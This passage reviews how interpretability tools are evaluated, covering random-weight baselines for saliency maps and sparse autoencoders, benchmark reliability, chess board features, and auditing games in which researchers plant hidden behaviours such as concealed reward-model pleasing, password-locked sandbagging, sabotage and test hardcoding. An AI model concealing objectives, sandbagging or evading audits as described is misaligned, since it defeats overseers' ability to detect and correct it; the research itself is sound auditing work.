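Nobody can count the true features in a real network's activations, but researchers can check whether a score depends on learning at all. This check comes from work on saliency maps, heatmaps that mark the pixels most relevant to an image classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains what the classifier learned should change. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM did not. The unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The researchers also compared classifiers trained on correct and shuffled labels, and Guided Backprop highlighted plausible parts of the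 image even when the labels were shuffled.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result, reporting that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backprop now passed, with maps that highlighted the object each network needed to identify and looked different from those of a random network. The objection is fair, because if an image contains only one object, even a correct map may look much like an outline of it. A random control works best when the correct explanation for the trained network is clearly different from the one the random network would produce.

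Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the weight test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the two sets of SAEs had similar reconstruction and automated interpretability scores. As a control, they fed a trained model random vectors in place of words, so that a given word had no consistent representation. Interpretability scores then fell nearly to chance, which shows that the scoring could detect a lack of structure.

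SAEs trained on random networks probably score well because text is already structured. A random network gives similar activations to repeated uses of a word, and an SAE can turn these into a latent that fires on that word. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. The latents from random models may therefore describe the activations accurately, but a high score is not evidence that the network learned those features.

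Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, alongside three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
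- Frozen encoder: the directions that determine when each latent fires stay random, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives the average scores for BatchTopK with 160 active latents per input.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing (one latent) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
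| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Latents in the restricted SAEs had sensible descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, which is slightly too strong. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline comes that close on all of them. Across two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

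The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with almost any other. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a decoder that reached 0.6 would have learned a lot. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of fully matching a given feature, but a partial match may be enough for a good score. When they required a similarity of 0.95, which lowers the possible match to about 0.3, sparse probing fell only to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68.

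The completely frozen versions are therefore better controls, and they do worse. But in sparse probing, where guessing scores 0.5, even the frozen encoder achieves well over half of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance, and the test selects those.

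An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on causal editing, because the score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of other facts. In a later layer of the same model, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the restricted ones scored 0.49 to 0.51. These scores are probably similar because editing barely worked for any of the SAEs.

The experiment shows that a good score on one of these metrics is weak evidence of real features unless a random baseline scores much worse. Researchers can make this comparison for AlphaZero as easily as for a language model, because they don't need to know the right answers.

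### Do the benchmarks track quality?

A metric might still be useful for choosing between SAEs even if a high score proves little. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this for SAEBench, the most widely used collection of SAE metrics. He trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic features from SynthSAEBench, where each SAE's true quality is known, and checked whether better SAEs received higher scores.

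Sparse probing passed. For concepts that combined features inside and outside the range the SAEs were expected to learn, its rank correlation with MCC was 0.55 using one latent and 0.82 using sixteen. For concepts made only of features outside that range, the correlation was slightly negative, as expected for a control. A version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable metric in the study's tests on a real language model. However, sparse probing scores saturate. With sixteen latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

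Two metrics, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, failed. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most important to a probe for one concept, such as a profession, and checks whether that probe loses more accuracy than probes for related concepts. Its correlation with MCC was −0.03 at the standard setting of ten latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example where all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents for gender are removed. Its correlation with MCC was 0.65 with ten latents removed but −0.64 with 500, meaning that better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with ten, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On the real language model, scores on both metrics also fell during training when 500 latents were removed.

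Chanin could not check automated interpretability or causal editing against known features, because both require natural language and the synthetic features have no meaning. This gap matters for chess networks, where people also interpret features by reading a latent's top examples and describing them. The interpretability score was repeatable, varying by 0.5% between runs on the same SAE, but it could still be wrong.

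Sparse probing can succeed here despite its poor results against random baselines because it can rank SAEs correctly even when chance correlations raise all their scores. But the ranking becomes unreliable when the SAEs are similar. In a comparison of four Matryoshka variants, each trained three times, only 7 of 34 measurements clearly separated the variants, and four of those were measures of reconstruction.

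Another check, which requires no known features, is to train the same SAE twice from different random starts and compare the results. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features appeared in both runs. A feature found in only one run may still be real, since each run could find a different part of a larger set. But it would be unwise to explain a superhuman move with a latent that appears in only one run.

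### Chess and Othello boards as known features

Board games offer a compromise between synthetic data and ordinary language, because a program can work out exactly which pieces are where. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random games of Othello. Earlier work had shown that the models track the board internally. Each known feature is a statement such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and Othello has 128.

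The first metric, coverage, finds the latent that best detects each statement and averages their F1 scores. For a set *G* of statements,

coverage = (1/|*G*|) Σ max F1(latent *i* above threshold *t*, statement *g*),

where the sum runs over the statements *g* in *G* and the maximum is over latents and thresholds. The second metric, board reconstruction, uses 1,000 games to find latents that are at least 95% precise for a statement. On 1,000 new games, it predicts that the statement is true whenever any of its latents fires, and scores the resulting boards by F1.

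| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An SAE can capture the board well without having one latent per piece, which can explain the gap between coverage and reconstruction. Suppose five latents each fire in a different fifth of the positions with a knight on f3, and never otherwise. Each has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is only 0.33, yet together they detect the knight every time. Lin and colleagues gave the same explanation for the low recall of individual features in Leela.

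These metrics also showed that SAEs with 8,192 latents captured more of the board than those with 4,096, although the larger SAEs did no better on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity. The metrics clearly separated trained networks from random ones, which the interpretability scores in language models did not. Heap and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the data, because individual words already correspond to rare, meaningful concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

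But board state is an easy target. Linear probes recover it almost perfectly, so it is present in a simple form, and a network that predicts legal moves has to track it. The labels are exact, and researchers knew what to look for. A strategic idea unknown to humans may have none of these advantages. Karvonen and colleagues also tested strategic properties such as pins, but they had to choose these from existing chess knowledge, and coverage varied widely from one property to another. They acknowledge that their metrics depend on what researchers already consider important.

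These metrics are also harder to interpret for AlphaZero or Leela, whose networks receive the board as input. The language models had to work out the position from a list of moves, which a network with random weights can't do. A version of Leela with random weights would still receive the position directly, and its activations would probably preserve some of that information. A high board score for Leela would therefore be weak evidence of what it had learned unless an SAE trained on the random version scored much lower.

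### The case for SAEs as a source of hypotheses

*Position*, a 2025 paper, recommends using SAEs to find concepts nobody has specified, such as unknown factors that bias a model's outputs or predict health outcomes. It accepts that SAEs may be worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a concept someone can already name, but argues that these negative results do not count against using SAEs for discovery.

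This argument is a good defence against the finding that supervised probes outperform SAEs, but a weaker one against the random baselines, which concern whether the latents are features of the network at all. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

False discoveries matter less when they are easy to check. If a latent seems to predict a disease, researchers can test the prediction on new patients. They would learn something about the disease even from a random direction that passed, though not about how the model works. To check a latent from a superhuman chess network, researchers usually ask a strong player, whose judgment is weak evidence about an unfamiliar idea. An SAE is still a sensible way to generate candidate features for such a network, but its scores can't replace a test of whether the network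 uses them.

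## Can the tools uncover behaviours planted in language models?

A more direct test of a tool is whether it helps someone discover a fact they didn't know. Researchers can run this test by hiding a behaviour in a language model and asking other people, or other AI systems, to find it. They call the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of humans. The researchers know what they planted, so they can check the investigators' answers.

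### Planting the behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and gave each of them one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others need a particular context. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a specific law comes up, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The procedure has four steps:

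1. Describe the behaviour to another language model, which acts it out in conversations or writes documents about it.
2. Fine-tune the target model (train it further) on the results. These are either 6,000 conversations, half of which show the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model has it.
3. Press the model to admit to the behaviour, rewrite the answers in which it does, and train it towards the rewritten answers.
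4. Check in 50 scenarios that the model shows the behaviour more than the original Llama does.

Steps 2 and 3 each have two versions, so each behaviour has four models. Without step 3, models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations did so on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues reduced these rates to about 2% and 1% with the stronger version of step 3.

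Step 4 matters because failing to find a behaviour that is barely present shouldn't count against an investigator. AuditBench also includes smaller models based on Qwen 3 14B. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested their own method on seven AuditBench models. They first screened the candidates using preregistered criteria for how clearly each model showed its behaviour compared with the original Qwen.

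### Playing the game

In an auditing game, a red team plants a behaviour in a model, a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the red team did, and a referee or a fixed rule decides whether the blue team succeeded. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed these games as a way to validate audits. They trained a language model to please reward models, the networks that score its answers during training, even where this didn't serve the user. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

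Four teams tried to find the objective planted in the model. The three that had its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with it, did not. *The Model Organism Lottery* recounts that inspecting SAE features was one of the techniques that led teams to the answer. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the result is better evidence for the value of extra access in general than for the value of interpretability. The comparison also rests on a single team without that access.

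People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic also used the game while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on a new model.

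An auditor must avoid false alarms as well as find real behaviours, because a tool that flagged every model would catch every real case. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, designed a game that penalises false alarms. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, for example to hide a dangerous ability. The red team supplied five models: two sandbaggers and three harmless decoys with odd habits such as overusing double negatives. Each sandbagger had a secret password that raised its score on some test by at least 10 percentage points, which proved that it had the hidden ability. To win, the blue team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each decoy, and give the referee understandable evidence.

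The blue team lost, classifying only one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three decoys. Linear probes for deception flagged one sandbagger across many of the tests, but the decoys' habits also triggered them. In a second phase, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored every sandbagger's performance, but it sometimes improved the decoys as well, and the team's final score was two out of five. SAEs looked promising only after the game, when the investigators knew the answers, and Taylor and colleagues say this is not strong evidence that SAEs would have won the team the game.

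Whether the tools uncover a planted behaviour depends heavily on how hard the red team tries to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones, but nobody had trained the three models to hide their sabotage.

### Which tools helped on AuditBench

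Sheshadri and colleagues used their 56 models to compare tools. Their investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the target, and in most configurations it has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model decides whether any is right. The researchers ran this 16 times on every target in each of 13 configurations.

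With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tools were black-box, meaning that they use only the target's inputs and outputs:

- **Text completion** has the target continue a piece of raw text outside the chat format.
- **User sampling** has the target write the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Prefilling** supplies the opening words of the target's answer.

With the basic versions of these tools, the agent's success rate was 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than with chat alone. The tools helped only when a second language model generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. The success rate then rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling.

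White-box tools, which read or alter the target's activations, did less well. The agent could use SAE features, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the easiest group of targets to audit, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the targets with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have.

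An SAE sometimes helped the agent find a planted behaviour. For one model that opposes AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. Given a list of SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two prompting methods, prefilling and text completion with generated prompts.

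Good evidence also didn't always lead to a correct guess. For a model that cheats on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code, the SAE returned a feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A low success rate may mean that the tool's output was uninformative or that Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't use it, and the tools might rank differently with a stronger investigator.

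Testing for a suspected behaviour may be easier than working out which behaviour to suspect. Kane and colleagues fine-tune a small share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and measure how readily the model adopts it. They tried this on five models that misbehave only when their instructions imply that nobody will review the answer. Ten prompting attacks produced the behaviour about as often in these models as in clean copies, but fine-tuning 5% of the parameters distinguished all five from their copies. However, the auditor has to name the behaviour in advance, which investigators of a superhuman system usually can't do.

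AuditBench's scoring is also lenient, since it does not penalise an agent for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Someone with ten explanations of an AlphaZero move, one of them correct, would have no ground truth for identifying the correct one.

### Pando and the elicitation confounder

The regulation example shows a general problem with auditing games. An investigator who succeeds with a white-box tool might have got the same information just by questioning the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and controls for it by fixing how many of the model's answers the investigator sees and deciding in advance what the model will say about itself.

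The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a different hidden rule. In the car-purchase scenario, the model reads a description of a car and decides whether to buy it. Five of the description's ten fields take one of two values: brand (Toyota or BMW), colour, drivetrain, interior and condition (new or used). The other five are numbers: year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price. The rule is a randomly generated decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. For example, a one-field rule might be to buy any used car, and a two-field rule might be to buy used cars under $50,000 and new cars over $50,000. They trained each copy on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it followed its rule at least 95% of the time.

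The copies also differ in how they explain themselves:

- **Faithful:** the model learned to follow its decision with the true reason, such as "yes, because the condition is used".
- **Absent:** the model learned to give only the decision.
- **Misleading:** the model learned to give a reason from a second rule that shares no fields with the real one.

The test then runs as follows:

1. The investigator sees ten randomly chosen cars and the model's decision on each.
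2. It also receives the output of one tool on the same ten cars.
3. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, reads all this and writes down the rule it infers.
4. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other cars, and the score is the share of the model's decisions it predicts correctly.

The table gives the average accuracy over three scenarios (cars, films and policy violations) and all four rule sizes. The 90% confidence intervals for the rows that use a language model are about ±2 points.

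| Information added to the ten decisions | Absent | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
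| Nothing, but a program votes over possible trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the explanations were faithful, asking the model worked better than any tool. When they were absent or misleading, only the two gradient-based methods helped, by roughly 3 to 5 points. Both estimate how much each word of the description affects the model's preference for "yes" over "no", and one of them, RelP, modifies the calculation to improve the estimate. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing (which maps the features linking the input to the output) did not reliably improve on the ten decisions alone.

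The tools gave different results for a used white BMW from 2016, when the hidden rule was to buy if the car is used. RelP ranked condition highest with a score of 7.85, just ahead of price at 6.82. The logit lens showed "yes" as the leading word by the middle layers, but the investigator already had that decision. The SAE features with the largest estimated effect in the last layer included one for "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions".

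RelP's advantage was largest, at about 10 points, with only three example decisions. When the rule used four fields, every method scored between 57% and 61%, but RelP still helped to identify the right fields. The F1 score for the fields in the inferred rule was 56.7% with RelP and 34.0% without a tool. A better list of fields improved the predictions only a little, because knowing which fields matter doesn't reveal the price or mileage at which the decision changes.

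### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can contribute. Let *D* be the ten cars and decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new car and *Y* the model's decision on it. Write Acc for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information. Then

Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

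*I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output adds to what the other information reveals about the decision. If the explanation already reveals the rule, *I* is close to zero and no tool can improve the prediction.

To prove this, suppose the probability of a "yes" is *p* without the tool's output and *q* with it. The best guess is right with probability ½ + |*p* − ½| without the tool and ½ + |*q* − ½| with it, so the tool can raise accuracy by at most the average of |*q* − *p*|. By Pinsker's inequality, |*q* − *p*| is at most the square root of half the divergence between the two forecasts. The average divergence is *I*, and because the square root is concave, the average of |*q* − *p*| is at most the square root of *I*/2.

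For a gain of 5 percentage points, 0.05 ≤ √(*I*/2), so *I* must be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. This is a small requirement, since the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries 0.69 nats. The bound is mainly useful for showing when a tool can't provide any further gain.

The bound also applies only to a predictor that makes perfect use of its information, and GPT-5.1 probably doesn't. The last row of the table comes from a program that generates 200,000 candidate trees, discards those that contradict the ten decisions and takes a vote among the rest. It uses no information from inside the model, yet it scores within a point of plain gradients in the absent condition and almost equals RelP in the misleading one. The program has an advantage because it considers only trees, and the rule is a tree. Still, part of the gain from gradients could come from helping GPT-5.1 reason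 about the ten decisions, and the bound doesn't limit such gains.

### Why most of the tools failed

Zhong and colleagues used 80 car-purchase models that give no explanations to find out what information the tools extract. They converted each tool's output into an importance score for every field. For the five two-valued fields, they calculated how much of the variation in the scores depends on which field is being scored, how much more depends on the field's value, and how much more depends on whether the hidden rule uses the field, which is the only one of the three that helps an investigator.

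| Source of the scores | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, most active | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE features, weighted towards rare ones | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The SAE descriptions in the fifth row mentioned a car's condition about 110 times per input in models whose rule ignores it and 123 times in models whose rule depends on it. They never mentioned colour in either case. RelP's average score for condition rose from 2.5 in models that ignore it to 9.0 in models that use it. Over all ten fields, RelP's scores separated used fields from unused ones with an average AUROC of 0.90, while the SAE scores had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51, which is about chance. This is direct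 evidence that RelP detects the rule and doesn't just help GPT-5.1 reason.

The explanation is plausible because a model that reads about a used BMW represents the car's condition and brand whatever rule it follows, so a tool that lists what the activations contain will report both. Gradient-based scores instead reflect how much each field affects the decision.

But the analysis doesn't cover circuit tracing, which is supposed to show how features affect the output. Zhong and colleagues had to filter its results and cut them to about 200,000 tokens so that GPT-5.1 could read them, and the useful part may have been removed or hard to find in what remained. The SAEs also came from the original Gemma, before anyone planted a rule, so they may have had no features for it. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning, which might have kept the models closer to the original, didn't reliably help. The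 fine-tuning may also matter. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the models and found that the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability.

Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to build a better investigator. It made 78 attempts and discarded more than 45, including several uses of SAE features and attention weights. The best version beat RelP by only 1 to 2 points and found no new source of information about the rule.

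### What a planted answer offers superhuman tasks

Auditing games reproduce an important part of the superhuman problem, because the investigator has no answer to compare an explanation with. Pando does this especially well because its rules are random. Knowing about cars doesn't help an investigator judge whether a proposed rule is right, much as a grandmaster's knowledge may not help in judging AlphaZero's reason for a strange queen move. In AuditBench, by contrast, an investigator can make some progress by guessing which kinds of misbehaviour researchers would think of planting.

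Pando's comparison with a black-box baseline would also work on a chess network. Researchers could show an investigator some of AlphaZero's moves, with and without a tool's output, and measure how well the investigator predicts the next moves. AlphaZero can't explain itself in words, so this test would resemble Pando's absent condition, where models gave no explanation and most of the tools added nothing.

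The games don't test whether tools can uncover the unnamed concepts that make superhuman systems hard to explain. Somebody wrote down every planted behaviour before training, and the investigator has to answer in words, so one that correctly isolated an unnamed concept would have nothing to submit. Pando's largest rules use only four labelled fields and fit in a few lines, yet no method predicted them well. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy for some tools to detect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that three activation-reading tools that had succeeded in earlier auditing games gave no benefit on behaviours that nobody had planted.

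A researcher could fine-tune Leela to avoid a certain kind of exchange and ask a blue team to find what had changed. This would test the tools on a network that plays better than any human, but a human would still have thought of the hidden rule.

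## Do results on planted behaviours carry over to ordinary models?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a trained model on thousands of examples of that behaviour alone. Ordinary training is far more varied, and a model learns its behaviours alongside everything else. If narrow training makes a behaviour unusually easy or hard to find, a tool's score on models with planted behaviours may be a poor guide to its performance on an ordinary language model, let alone on AlphaZero.

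### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for side effects of this kind by subtraction. They ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated text through a model organism and through the model it came from. At a middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations:

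*δ* = average of (*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)).

If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles the planted topic, *δ* should contain nothing about that topic, because the texts don't mention it. To read *δ*, the researchers applied the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word and records which word comes out. They also steered the model by adding a multiple of *δ* while it answered unrelated requests.

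All three revealed the training. One model had learned to give risky financial advice. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer began "Triple the risk to make returns?" Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

An agent built on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each of 33 organisms had learned. It identified the broad objective of 91% of them with these readings and five questions to the model, but only 39% without the readings, even with 50 questions. *Diff Mining* reports that comparing the two models' outputs on unrelated text, without their activations, also reveals traces of the training.

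The traces seem specific to narrow training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no readable traces. Minder and colleagues also subtracted the activations of the model from before its chat training, so that *δ* covered both the chat training and the planted behaviour. The agent did about as well as before, so the traces of the small, narrow dataset stood out against a much broader change.

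Their explanation is overfitting. Every example in the narrow dataset shares a topic, so the model can reduce its training error by leaning towards that topic all the time. To test this, they put the original model's activations back along the direction *δ* and left every other direction alone:

*h̃* = *P h*(original) + (*I* − *P*) *h*(fine-tuned), where *P* = *δδ*ᵀ/‖*δ*‖².

Error on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, so the bias was helping there. On unrelated text, error fell in two of the three, as expected if the bias is harmful elsewhere. In the third, a small Gemma model, error rose slightly, but replacing activations along control directions raised it by a similar amount.

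Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. Even adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 narrow ones made a large difference. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad topic. But the models, most clearly Llama, also learned the planted facts less well. The lower grades might therefore be partly due to a weaker behaviour, which would be harder to find.

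### One behaviour, seven training methods

*The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, controls for the strength of the behaviour. The researchers planted three harmless quirks in OLMo 2 1B, a small language model with public training data. One was a set of eight false facts about baking cakes, including that the oven should be at 450°F. The others were a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

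They trained models on example conversations, on invented documents, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns to favour one answer in each pair. They ran each kind of training with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods. For the seventh, they reran OLMo's own preference training with the quirk in less than 2.5% of its roughly 378,000 pairs. This "integrated" version is the closest to how a real model might learn an unwanted behaviour. They also made versions based on Gemma 3 1B, bringing the total to 61 organisms. Another 96 models learned a quirk through distillation, in which a "student" model trains on answers from a "teacher", here a model of the other family that already showed the quirk.

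The team adjusted the amount and speed of training until model versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all came within six percentage points of the integrated version. AuditBench did not match its models this way, so some of its differences between training methods may reflect how strongly the models showed their quirks.

Four tools were then used to try to read the quirks from activation differences: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, which corrects the logit lens for changes in how the model represents information from layer to layer. The table shows the logit lens results for the submarine quirk in OLMo. The score is the total probability of quirk-related words among the lens's top 100, so a score of 1 would mean that the lens produced only quirk-related words.

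| Training method | Answers showing the quirk | Score at last layer | Score one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 75.2% | 0.687 | 0.003 |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 | 0.008 |
| DPO | 74.9% | 0.208 | 0.101 |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 | 0.012 |

At the last layer, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, although the models behave almost alike. The model that is easiest to read at that layer is the hardest to read one layer earlier. If an auditor tested only one model at one layer, their conclusion about the logit lens would depend heavily on which model and layer they chose.

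The ranking of the training methods also changed from quirk to quirk, and often between OLMo and Gemma. The spread is probably not noise, because shuffling the training data made little difference. However, Szablewski and colleagues checked this only for the cake facts. The most consistent pattern was that activation oracles and steering did worst, or nearly worst, on the integrated version. The logit lens was an exception on Italian food.

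Distillation made the quirks even harder to identify. With activation oracles, an investigator identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on directly trained organisms, 16.3% on students distilled from such organisms, and 5.6% on students of DPO-trained teachers. This may be because the original training data is stylistically odd, whereas a student is trained only on its teacher's normal-looking answers.

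Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make planted behaviours harder to detect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and left it about the same in four. This supports the suspicion that mixing worked for Minder and colleagues partly by weakening the behaviour. But the two studies mixed in different data, and about 36% of the examples in one dataset used in the later study were duplicates, so the disagreement isn't settled.

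These are very small models with trivial quirks, and the integrated method alters only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect that quirks planted earlier would be harder to find. Activation oracles and the logit lens also generally did worse when the team ran them without access to the model from before the quirk was planted. AlphaZero has no otherwise identical version that lacks the concept behind its queen move. The closest substitutes are versions saved earlier in training, but they differ from the final network in everything it learned afterwards.

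### When the organism is damaged

So far the worry has been that artificial organisms are too easy. Wang and colleagues found a case where they may be too hard. They propose that a model organism should meet three criteria:

- **Behaviour:** it shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and rarely otherwise.
- **General ability:** it still does about as well as the original model on tests of knowledge (MMLU) and conversation (MT-Bench).
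- **Naturalness:** its written reasoning is hard to tell apart from the original model's, and its activations on unrelated text don't give the behaviour away.

Builders have mostly trained organisms with only the first in mind. When Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the car-purchase models from Pando, the models scored 86% on conversation but only 47% on the naturalness of their reasoning, where 100% means indistinguishable from the original. Two of the cake models from the Lottery study showed the false facts equally often, but one answered ordinary questions by repeating itself.

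The damage matters because the logit lens worked better on less damaged models. Across 19 Lottery organisms, its success at revealing a model's quirk had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's general knowledge, 0.61 with its conversation quality and 0.58 with its natural reasoning. This seems to contradict the idea that artificial organisms make the tools look better than they are.

The two findings can both be true, because narrow training can spread the planted topic into unrelated text, which makes the topic easier to find, and also disrupt the representations that a tool depends on. The logit lens, for example, works only if intermediate activations resemble what the output stage normally receives, and in a badly damaged model they may not. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but it would explain why the lens works better on a less damaged model even when other artefacts of training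 also help it.

The studies also define "natural" differently. Szablewski and colleagues call an organism realistic if it acquired its quirk in a realistic way, while Wang and colleagues measure how much the finished model resembles the original. An integrated model can be realistic by the first definition and have the lowest logit-lens score in the table above.

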